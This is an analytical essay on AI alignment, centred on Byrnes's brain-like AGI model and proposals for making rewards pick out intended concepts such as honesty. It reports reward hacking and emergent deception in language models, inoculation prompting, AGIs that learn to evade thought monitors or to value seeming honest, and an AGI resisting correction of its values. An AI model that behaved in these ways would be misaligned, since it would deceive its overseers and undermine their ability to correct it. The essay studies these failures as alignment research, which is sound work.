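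The researchers' labels for the options may not match what the learner uses to choose. A child who picks the object of the same shape may be looking for something of the same kind, as Diesendruck and Bloom argued. An agent that picks the object of the same colour may be responding to one of three grids of numbers. Researchers had to test a different pair of objects, such as the gem and the green line, to reveal this, because testing more children or more mazes with the same pair would not.

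Byrnes thinks people share concepts because their brains learn in nearly the same way in similar surroundings. The maze agents all had the same algorithm and very similar surroundings, yet some came to rely on red and others on green, depending on the random seed. People's surroundings are far richer, and may favour one concept much more strongly than a black maze favours red or green. But two AGIs built to the same plan could still come to value different things, and tests on one would then be an unreliable guide to the other.

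### Language models that learn to cheat

Large language models first learn to predict text that people have written. Developers then train them further, partly with rewards. Researchers have found that this later training can teach much more than its examples contain. For instance, models trained to write insecure code may start giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment.

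Rewards can have the same effect. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in November 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, by passing the automatic checks without solving the problem, also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage work in other situations. The rewards fitted both "pass the checks by any means" and something like "be the kind of agent that cheats", and the model behaved as though it had learned the broader lesson.

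In October 2025, two groups proposed a remedy that both call inoculation prompting. Developers leave the examples and rewards unchanged, but add an instruction during training that asks for or permits the bad behaviour. They remove the instruction before anyone uses the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code with an instruction that began "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When the instruction was removed after training, the models showed hardly any of the broader misbehaviour.

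Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, sketch a reason. Call the level of a bad trait that the rewards favour T*, and the level the model already shows under the instruction Tₛ. Training with the instruction raises the trait from Tₛ to T*, and some fraction k of the rise carries over to situations without the instruction:

rise without the instruction ≈ k · (T* − Tₛ)

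Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rewards favour cheating on 60% of tasks and the model starts out cheating on 5%. Ordinary training raises cheating by 55 percentage points. If an instruction to cheat makes the model cheat on 60% of tasks before training, there is nothing left to reinforce and cheating doesn't rise. If the instruction only raises cheating to 20% and k is 0.8, training adds 0.8 × 40, or 32 points. Developers can therefore test many instructions with little compute before training, and keep whichever produces the most bad behaviour.

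It is unclear whether models avoid learning the trait or learn to show it only in certain contexts. Tan and colleagues found that their models still misbehaved readily when told "You are evil", and misbehaved somewhat when told "You write insecure code" or when secure code was mentioned. So, at least in that experiment, the models had learned the trait and tied it to contexts resembling the training.

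The latest follow-ups address these weaknesses. *Inoculation Adapters* (June 2026) reports that the instructions often fail to produce the bad trait, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests. The formula predicts that such instructions will protect poorly. The paper proposes replacing the instruction with an adapter, a small add-on to the network, partly so that fewer unexpected prompts bring the behaviour back. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) describes a related method, which labels training examples by how they were evaluated so that a model can learn how weak feedback relates to the behaviour its developers want. The method has had only two trials, both deliberately small.

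Inoculation prompting changes what a model learns from a reward without changing the reward. Attention had a similar effect in Leong's game, where the credit for a win depended on what the player was attending to. An instruction that permits cheating also provides another explanation for the reward, because the model can now earn it by following instructions. It is unknown whether anything like this explanation operates inside the model, and the formula does not depend on it.

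### Whether this applies to a brain-like AGI

Byrnes doubts that findings like these carry over to the kind of AGI he expects, because he thinks language models and brains acquire behaviour in different ways. A language model learns to predict what a person would write next and then writes it, so predicting an action and performing it are nearly the same thing. In a brain they are separate, so someone who expects a colleague to lie does not start lying as a result. A person's actions depend on their value function, which rewards have trained from the start.

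On this view, a language model starts reward training already able to behave like many kinds of people, including honest assistants, cheats and villains. A modest amount of reward mainly changes which of them it imitates. That would explain why models that learn to cheat on programming tasks also become deceitful, since the characters people write about often do both. It would also explain why a one-sentence instruction can have such a large effect. A brain-like AGI could know about villains without having any tendency to act like one. It would treat an instruction as one more thing it had heard, and its motives would have to come from its reward function.

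One reply is that developers now train language models much more heavily with rewards than they once did, and the contrast weakens as more of a model's behaviour comes from rewards. Another is that the basic problem does not depend on human text. The coin and maze agents were trained without any text, and they still learned goals that their designers had not intended. Finally, if Byrnes is wrong that language models will fall short of AGI, results on them matter directly, regardless of how brains work.

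Another reply starts from Byrnes's own model, in which credit depends on what the learner thinks caused the reward. Permission can change that belief. If parents explain that bluffing is allowed in a card game, a child who then wins by bluffing has less reason to conclude that deceiving people is rewarded in general. If a brain-like AGI assigned credit in a similar way, a well-timed explanation could affect which concept gained value, even though it didn't directly control the AGI's behaviour.

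This reply makes it plausible that context would matter in a brain-like AGI too, but does not make it likely that the same technique would work. Inoculation prompting relies on the model already behaving badly when asked, which is easy to arrange in a system trained to continue any text. An AGI that did only what its value function favoured might ignore the request, and the rewards would then reinforce cheating as before.

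## Proposals for making a reward pick out the intended concept

People can feel bad just from hearing that a friend is hurt. If Byrnes's model of the brain is right, some largely innate circuit in the steering subsystem must be responding to that thought. But the learning subsystem acquires the concept of a particular friend only after birth. Programmers of a brain-like AGI would have a similar difficulty if they wanted to reward honesty, because they would write the reward function before the AGI had a concept of honesty for the function to refer to.

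### Why a genome cannot look up a concept

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that innate circuits mostly do not refer to learned concepts. He first considers programmers who want an AI to value trees and expect it to learn a fairly human-like concept of a tree. Before training, they can't write a rule that measures how many trees the AI believes there are, because they don't know which parts of the network will encode the concept, or how.

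The genome has the same limitation. It can specify a circuit that responds to signals from the eye, such as an inborn detector for cute faces, because the cells that carry those signals are always in the same place. But it can't specify a circuit that fires whenever someone thinks about death, family or being cheated, because it can't encode in advance where the brain will represent those concepts.

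A circuit that finds a concept by its location in the brain works only if the concept forms in roughly the same place in everyone. Turner argues that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas in the brain. A circuit that checked the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it in them, yet they still care about other people, so such a circuit can't be what makes people care.

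Turner concludes that at least one of three things is true: evolution overcame the problem in a way that programmers could copy, evolution overcame it in a way that they could not, or the genome never refers directly to most concepts and human values grow out of much simpler rewards. Turner favours the last. In 2022 Turner put the chance that the genome refers directly to several interesting kinds of thought at under 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation, and then lowered it to 3%.

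One reader of the essay disagreed, pointing out that animals had circuits for regulating hunger and fear long before they had a cortex. The newer, learned parts of the brain have to predict the state of the body, so thinking about an armed stranger activates the old fear circuits without the genome having to locate a concept of danger. Turner expects that some of this happens but has seen no evidence that it gives the genome access to abstract ideas. Another reader argued that a crude inborn detector can select a learned concept early in life, as when a chick becomes attached to its mother. Turner answered that such detectors respond to things the senses pick up directly, which the genome could always access.

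### How a crude detector could train a better one

Byrnes thinks innate drives can respond to learned concepts even though the genome cannot specify where those concepts are. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2025), Byrnes suggests that the genome specifies a predictor whose output always goes to the same place in the steering subsystem, and that a crude innate detector trains this predictor. Learned concepts that help predict the detector's signal then become connected to the output.

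Byrnes illustrates this with filial imprinting, in which a newly hatched gosling becomes attached to something it sees and follows it around. The sketch has four steps:

1. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a simple detector in the midbrain fires when something roughly mother-like is in view.
2. Each time it fires, it trains a dedicated predictor to give a high score to whatever the gosling is seeing.
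3. After those hours, training stops for good. The predictor now responds to that particular goose.
4. The steering subsystem uses the predictor's output to reward the gosling for being near its mother and for planning to get near her.

The detector is crude, since goslings can also imprint on boots and boxes. But it only has to work for three hours, in a place where anything mother-like is nearly always the mother. The program by Ullman and colleagues learned a concept of hands in a similar way, starting from a detector for moving objects.

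A second sketch explains why small children are often afraid of strangers but not of adults they know. The crude detector responds to any adult and triggers fear unless the child's predictors predict safety. If a stranger stays for a while and plays, and nothing bad happens, the fear fades and the predictors learn to predict comfort from this person. The drive can then distinguish familiar adults from strangers, even though the detector responds to both.

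Both sketches are hypotheses. Byrnes offers them mainly as practice in thinking about such circuits, and does not insist that the one about strangers describes real children.

### Reacting to another person's feelings

No detector in the eye could respond to "my friend is hurt", so responding to that thought requires another mechanism. Byrnes proposes one he calls a transient empathetic simulation. Over a person's lifetime, a predictor in their brain learns to produce a cringe signal when they are about to be punched in the stomach. The concept of being punched in the stomach overlaps with the concept of someone else being punched there, so watching another person take the blow produces a weaker cringe signal.

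An innate circuit can use that faint signal. It might combine the signal with the watcher's own state, how much the watcher likes the other person, and whether a human is in view. It could then issue a negative reward when a friend seems to be in pain, without having to find the concept of the friend.

The same signal could also lead to unkind reactions, such as displeasure at another person's happiness (envy) or pleasure at their suffering (schadenfreude). Byrnes has since focused on two reactions that might be useful in an AGI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), "Sympathy Reward" is a reward for thinking a friend feels good, or a penalty for thinking they feel bad. "Approval Reward" applies when the friend's feeling is about oneself. According to *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), it is strongest when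 two people are paying attention to each other.

The evidence for this is thin. Byrnes appeals to introspection, to how well the mechanism fits the rest of the model, and to the lack of any other obvious way to build social instincts. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes says that the hypotheses need much more experimental data. The mechanism also has a problem. Seeing someone else punched is not normally followed by a blow to one's own stomach, so an accurate predictor should learn to distinguish seeing a punch from receiving one, and the faint signal should disappear.

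### A reward triggered by thought alone

In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes uses spiders to explain why brains might need predictors of this kind. The genome can specify a detector that issues a negative reward when a big spider is in view, but not one for a spider that someone merely knows is nearby, because no sensory signal identifies that situation.

Suppose the detector gives a reward of −1 when a spider is visible and 0 otherwise. Someone sees a spider and shuts their eyes. Their value function might at first assign this situation −0.6, because it resembles seeing a spider. But the reward is 0. If each experience closes a fifth of the gap between the value and the reward, the value after ten experiences is −0.6 × 0.8¹⁰, or about −0.06. The person would learn that shutting their eyes is a good way to deal with spiders.

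This would not happen if generalization happened before the reward instead of after it. In Byrnes's proposal, a predictor trained by the spider detector also responds to the thought of an unseen spider, and the steering subsystem then issues a real negative reward. The value function keeps rating the situation as bad because the negative rewards continue. Similarly, someone who realizes that a confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment gets a reward at that moment, though nothing around them has changed.

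This solution makes the predictor the difficult part, because it must not learn from experience that unseen spiders never set off the detector. In the imprinting sketch, training stops. In the sketch about strangers, the steering subsystem sometimes accepts a prediction instead of correcting it. An AGI's designers would also have to decide when to stop correcting the predictor.

### Pointing with a word

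Designers may be able to skip some of this if the AGI already has the concept they want. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), Byrnes describes how they could attach value to that concept directly. He first imagines someone whose greatest hero says that the moon is wonderful. This person's value function changes, so that thoughts involving the moon become attractive. They may start to collect moon-themed cards and would be horrified by a plan to blow up the moon, although nobody has rewarded them for either reaction.

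To do something similar with an AGI, designers would first let it learn about the world and human language. They would then play it videos, record which of its artificial neurons are active when someone says "human flourishing", and set the value of that pattern very high and the value of everything else to zero. As when a child learns "teddy bear", the word and the concept are active together, but here the designers use the word to find the concept in the AGI.

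This proposal also has the child's mapping problem. The neurons might represent flourishing, a person saying the words, or a person saying the words in a video. The difference could be enormous if a thought's value is roughly a weighted sum of the values of its parts. Suppose the designers set the pattern's value to 10. If the pattern represents flourishing, a plan to cure a disease might match it with a weight of 0.6 and score 6. If it represents someone saying the phrase, a plan to fill the world with recordings might match it with a weight of 0.9 and score 9. Byrnes suggests checking when else the neurons are active and what they connect to before changing any values.

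The method works less well for honesty. The AGI can form the concept of flourishing by watching videos of people talking about it. But to find the pattern for "I am being sincerely helpful" or "I am being honest", designers would have to identify times when this was true of the AGI, and its behaviour would look the same if it were only pretending. Byrnes calls this the first-person problem.

Even if the designers find the right concept, the AGI will need to value other things, such as charging its batteries. Byrnes expects some of the value the AGI places on flourishing to spread to whatever promotes it. The AGI might later pursue those means at the expense of flourishing. The designers must also intervene after the AGI has the concept but before it is able and willing to resist.

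A reader commenting on *Plan for mediocre alignment* raised a further problem, that a learner can protect its own mistakes. Someone who values the moon but thinks it is a paper circle on the ceiling will protect the paper. If a friend offers to correct them, they will judge the offer by their present values, which count the paper as the moon, and may prefer not to change. Byrnes agreed that an AGI could fail in a similar way. Later rewards keep changing what people want, whereas this plan deliberately relies on a single edit. In 2023 Byrnes did not know whether the plan would lead to a good future, and he has since become more pessimistic about it.

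### Pointing with examples

Children learn the word "dog" mostly from examples of dogs, and designers could try to teach an AI a goal in a similar way. They would let the AI build a world-model from unlabelled observations, then show it a few situations in which things are going as people want. A classifier would learn what these situations have in common, and the AI would try to bring about more of it.

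The classifier might pick up the wrong features, as image classifiers sometimes treat grass as part of what makes something a dog. A better world-model should make such mistakes less common. But it would also make the classifier more likely to learn "what people would choose as an example" instead of the intended concept, because that fits every example in the training set, even bad ones included by accident. An AI with that goal could satisfy it with situations designed to look appealing, or with a pattern of flashing lights that somehow made people press the button marked "good".

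The similar hypothesis that "gavagai" applies to whatever people call "gavagai" is nearly harmless, because how people use a word largely determines what it means. But people's approval does not determine what is good for them in the same way, since someone can trick them into approving of something bad.

Counterexamples would help to some extent. Designers could include situations that look good but aren't, and label them as bad. But they can do this only for tricks they recognize, and people choose the new labels too.

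Designers could also borrow from the imprinting sketch. People would label moments in videos, and designers would use the labels to train a dedicated predictor. The AGI would later receive rewards according to how strongly its thoughts activated that predictor. Once training had stopped, the AGI could gain nothing by influencing the labellers. Designers would still be uncertain what the predictor had learned from the labels.

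### Inferring what the designers meant

Two-year-olds can use what a speaker has seen to work out what she means. An AI could likewise treat its reward function as evidence about what its designers wanted. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed two versions of this idea.

In inverse reward design, the AI assumes that its designers chose a reward function that worked well in the training environment they had in mind. Let g be a goal they might have, R the reward function they wrote and E the training environment. Then:

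P(g|R,E) ∝ P(g) · P(R|g,E)

The last term is high if an agent that maximized R in that environment would do well according to g. The formula has the same form as Bohn and colleagues' model of how children interpret a speaker. The reward function replaces the word, and the training environment is part of the common ground.

The usual example is a robot trained to cross grass and dirt by designers who never thought about lava. Their reward function contains no penalty for lava, so a robot that took the function literally would walk straight in. A robot that used the formula would recognize that its designers might have written the same function whatever they thought of lava, because there was none in training. It would remain uncertain about lava, and if it was cautious it would go around.

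The same reasoning could help with honesty. The AGI in the earlier example gives a probability of 0.3 to "lying is bad" and 0.7 to "getting caught lying is bad". Its designers can penalize only the lies they notice, so they would have written much the same reward function with either goal, and seeing that function doesn't change the AGI's probabilities. But if an unnoticed lie would gain the AGI 0.1 and lose it 1 if its designers object to lying itself, the expected result is 0.1 − 0.3 × 1 = −0.2, so the AGI does better to tell the truth. An AGI that knew a lot about people would also start with a probability well above 0.3 for "lying is bad".

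Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) treats the problem as a game between a person and a machine. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The machine therefore has a reason to watch the person and ask questions, and the person has a reason to teach. A child and an adult who wants the child to understand are in a similar situation.

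In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes objects that CIRL describes what designers would like to have and is "not a ground-truth reward function at all". A brain-like AGI learns its world-model from scratch, and nothing in that model is labelled "the person" or "what she wants". Programmers can't tell the AGI to maximize a quantity they can't locate. The same objection applies to inverse reward design, because the calculation above gives honest behaviour only if the AGI already cares what its designers object to.

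A defender of CIRL can reply that it was meant to define the problem, and that a good definition is useful even without a method for building the machine. CIRL also does not need a reward function in Byrnes's sense. If programmers write the part of the system that chooses actions, they can have it maximize its best estimate of the person's payoff, with no reward signal to misinterpret. This is a good answer when programmers write both the planner and the model of the person. It helps less with a brain-like AGI, whose value function comes from rewards, because designers would still need some way to attach value to "what the person wants".

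What people want can also change. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* points out that human goals are themselves underdetermined, and that others can manipulate them. It is hard to draw a general line between advice and manipulation. A speaker who says "modi" already has a toy in mind, but a person may not yet have decided what they want, and a machine trying to find out could influence the answer.

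### Rewarding thoughts as well as behaviour

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an agent does and what happens in the world. Almost all reward functions in AI research are behaviorist, and Byrnes argues that every such function will eventually produce an AGI that schemes. The alternative is to let the reward depend partly on what the agent is thinking. A monitor could compare what the AGI says with what it believes and penalize any mismatch, even when nobody else would notice the lie. The rewards would then fit "lying is bad" but not "getting caught by people is bad".

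Parents can't do this with words. The closest they can come is to ask a child who has just correctly called an animal a dog which other animals are dogs. This tests what the child thinks "dog" means, not just whether the first answer was right.

If the hypotheses about social drives are correct, human brains already compute rewards partly from thoughts. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers to give Byrnes's spouse a small bubble tea if Byrnes lets it destroy a planet of happy aliens, too far away ever to affect anyone on Earth. Most people would refuse such an offer, even though nobody would ever know and they would suffer no outward penalty for accepting. Byrnes's current explanation is that the reward function responds to a belief about whether the aliens are happy, so people would find it unpleasant just to know they had accepted.

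To build something similar, designers would need labels for some of the AGI's concepts, such as those for human emotions. Byrnes considers three ways to get them:

- The AGI could have human-like emotions of its own, so that its concepts of other people's emotions acquire labels in the way that transient empathetic simulation suggests.
- The AGI could learn about emotions by watching people, and programmers could then search its network for the concepts.
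- Programmers could build the concepts in by hand. Byrnes doubts that this makes sense, because the difficult part is how a concept relates to everything else, and that has to be learned.

The designers would also have to choose which thoughts to reward. Byrnes expects that Sympathy Reward alone would produce an AGI that maximized pleasure, perhaps by keeping everyone on drugs. Approval Reward might restrain it by making it take pride in being honest and respecting what people want. But an AGI that learned pride by seeking one person's approval could learn to seem honest to that person, because its rewards would always involve that person's approval but not always honesty.

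Byrnes therefore prefers a less direct route, which is to give an AGI a strong innate dislike of confusion along with human-like social drives. Some people who hate being confused come to take pride in finding out what is true and telling others, and such an AGI might do the same. Byrnes considers this the least bad plan available, but expects it to fail and does not yet fully understand how the process works in people.

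The main objection to rewarding thoughts is that training could teach the AGI to evade the monitor. If the AGI receives a penalty whenever the monitor detects a dishonest thought, it could learn to have fewer dishonest thoughts, or to have dishonest thoughts that the monitor can't recognize. Either would avoid the penalty, so the rewards are still ambiguous: they fit "lying is bad" and "thoughts that the monitor recognizes as lying are bad" equally well. Rewarding thoughts would still be an improvement if the monitor missed far fewer lies than people do, but the monitor would have to stay accurate during training that rewards the AGI for deceiving it.

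### Understanding an intention without adopting it

An AGI that has worked out what its designers intend may still have different goals. Byrnes borrows a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens prove that they created humanity. They say they meant people to eat their own children but made a mistake, which they would now like to correct. People would fully understand what their designers had intended and would fight to prevent the correction.

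One remedy would be to make an AGI that wants to adopt its designers' goals, but the designers would still have to install that goal by some other means. If they pressed a reward button whenever the AGI seemed to be adopting their goals, it might learn to want the button pressed, whatever it had to do to the people in charge of it.

*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* is more optimistic. It suggests that people get along partly by constantly simulating what others want, and that this simulation tends to come with a weak drive to give it to them. For example, doing something a stranger would like often feels good in itself. If the simulation and the drive are closely linked, an AI that learned to simulate people well would already be close to caring about what they want.

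Envy and schadenfreude are a problem for this view. An envious person also has to represent what someone else feels, but reacts by wishing them less of it. So in people, at least, the reaction seems to depend on more than the simulation. *Endogenous alignment* similarly argues that parents can use rewards and punishments to teach children to say "please" and not to hit because children already have instincts that make them teachable. The same rewards might not have the same effect on a learner without those instincts.

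The analogy with word learning is weakest here. Joint attention and pragmatic inference could help an AGI form an accurate concept of what its designers want, which several of these designs require. But neither would give the AGI a reason to act on that concept.

### Training past the right concept

Even if an AGI comes to value the right thing, later rewards may teach it to value something else. *What Values May an AI Learn?* gives the example of a chatbot that learns from human feedback. The chatbot's value function has access to its thoughts, including what it believes and what it thinks the user believes. If the user rewards answers that seem honest and helpful, the chatbot could learn to say what it believes or to say what it thinks the user believes.

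| The chatbot's answer | Matches its own belief | Matches the user's belief | Likely feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and the user agrees | Yes | Yes | Good |
| True, but the user thinks it is false | Yes | No | Bad |
| False, but the user thinks it is true | No | Yes | Good |
| False, and the user can tell | No | No | Bad |

The feedback matches the user's belief in every row, but the chatbot's own belief in only two. If training begins with questions on which the user is right, the chatbot could learn to value honesty. But each time the user is wrong, the value function predicts the wrong reward, and the correction makes the chatbot value honesty less and agreement with the user more. Valuing honesty and valuing agreement are about equally simple rules, so a preference for simple rules would not preserve honesty.

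A few mistakes by the user could be enough to make a learner favour the rival lesson over honesty. Suppose the learner starts out a million times more confident in honesty and expects 1% of feedback to be wrong. If the rival lesson predicts each of the user's mistakes exactly, every mistake multiplies the odds in its favour by 100, so three mistakes cancel out the million-to-one advantage. A value function may not calculate odds, but training also pushes it towards whatever predicts reward best. Unpredictable mistakes would do much less harm, because they would not favour the rival lesson.

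Children rarely have this trouble with words. Adults sometimes misname things, but their mistakes don't usually follow a pattern that would be a better hypothesis about a word's meaning than the correct one. If every adult made the same systematic mistakes, the mistaken use would become part of the word's meaning.

One remedy is to stop changing the value function once it has learned the intended concept. For this to work, the AGI must value honesty before it values seeming honest, and Byrnes doubts that it would. Seeming honest may be the easier concept to learn, because how an answer comes across affects what the other person does next, which a learning system is always trying to predict. Designers could also try to keep the AGI from learning how people evaluate it, but that would become harder as the AGI learned more about people.

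### When the concepts change

Stopping the training causes a different problem, because the AGI still has to learn new facts, and these can change the concepts it values. Byrnes gives the example of an AGI whose goal is to do what a certain person wants. At first it thinks of that person as having a single consistent set of wishes. Later it learns that people want contradictory things, that their wishes vary with the situation, and that these wishes arise from billions of neurons. The goal no longer refers to anything definite, and it isn't obvious what the AGI will do then. AI safety researchers call this an ontological crisis. Byrnes notes that it could happen after years of good behaviour, perhaps because the AGI reads a philosophy book.

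Byrnes sees a dilemma in whether designers should keep training the AGI's reactions on new labels. If they do, the AGI will eventually reach situations where the labels no longer match what the designers intended. If they stop, its concepts will drift away from what the old labels meant. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable but leans towards continuing, partly because people already live that way.

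Children's concepts change too. A child who learns that whales are not fish has to change what she means by "fish", but she can check the new meaning against how other people use the word. An AGI with fixed values could ask people what they now mean by "honesty", but it would heed the answer only if it already valued doing so.

### Shared natural concepts

All these designs would be easier if the AGI's concepts were much like ours. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, they probably will be. The researcher John Wentworth connects this hypothesis to the information about a thing that still matters at a distance (AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, 2022). Someone across a field from a tree might be affected by its height and whether it is still standing, but not by the position of every cell in it. Very different minds would then have reason to summarize the same clumps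 of matter as trees.

If this is right, an AGI's list of likely meanings for a reward would be short and much the same as its designers' list. According to the counting argument, any learner who needs only a few examples must have such a list. Finding a concept by playing the AGI a phrase would also be easier. Ontological crises might be less common, because a concept that reflects real structure in the world should survive new discoveries.

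It is uncertain how far the hypothesis extends. *What Values May an AI Learn?* accepts it for trees and many other things, but predicts that love and laughter will be less natural for a mind without circuits for them. It suggests that kindness and helpfulness may also be less natural than they seem to people. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have found some concepts they recognize, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and many features they can't interpret. Those features may be alien concepts, or the researchers may not yet have found the right way to examine them.

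Sharing human concepts would still not settle the case of the lying AGI, because honesty and not getting caught are both ordinary concepts that any AGI that understood people would have. The hypothesis could rule out bizarre readings of the reward, much as the whole-object bias rules out undetached rabbit parts, but it gives no reason to expect the AGI to choose honesty over not getting caught, the most dangerous alternative.

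*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that an AI's motives need not use human concepts, as long as they lead to safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs that the AI actually encounters. An AGI whose idea of honesty differed from ours could still be safe if the two ideas matched in every situation where it could do serious harm. Designers would have to find out where the two differ without testing the AGI in such situations.
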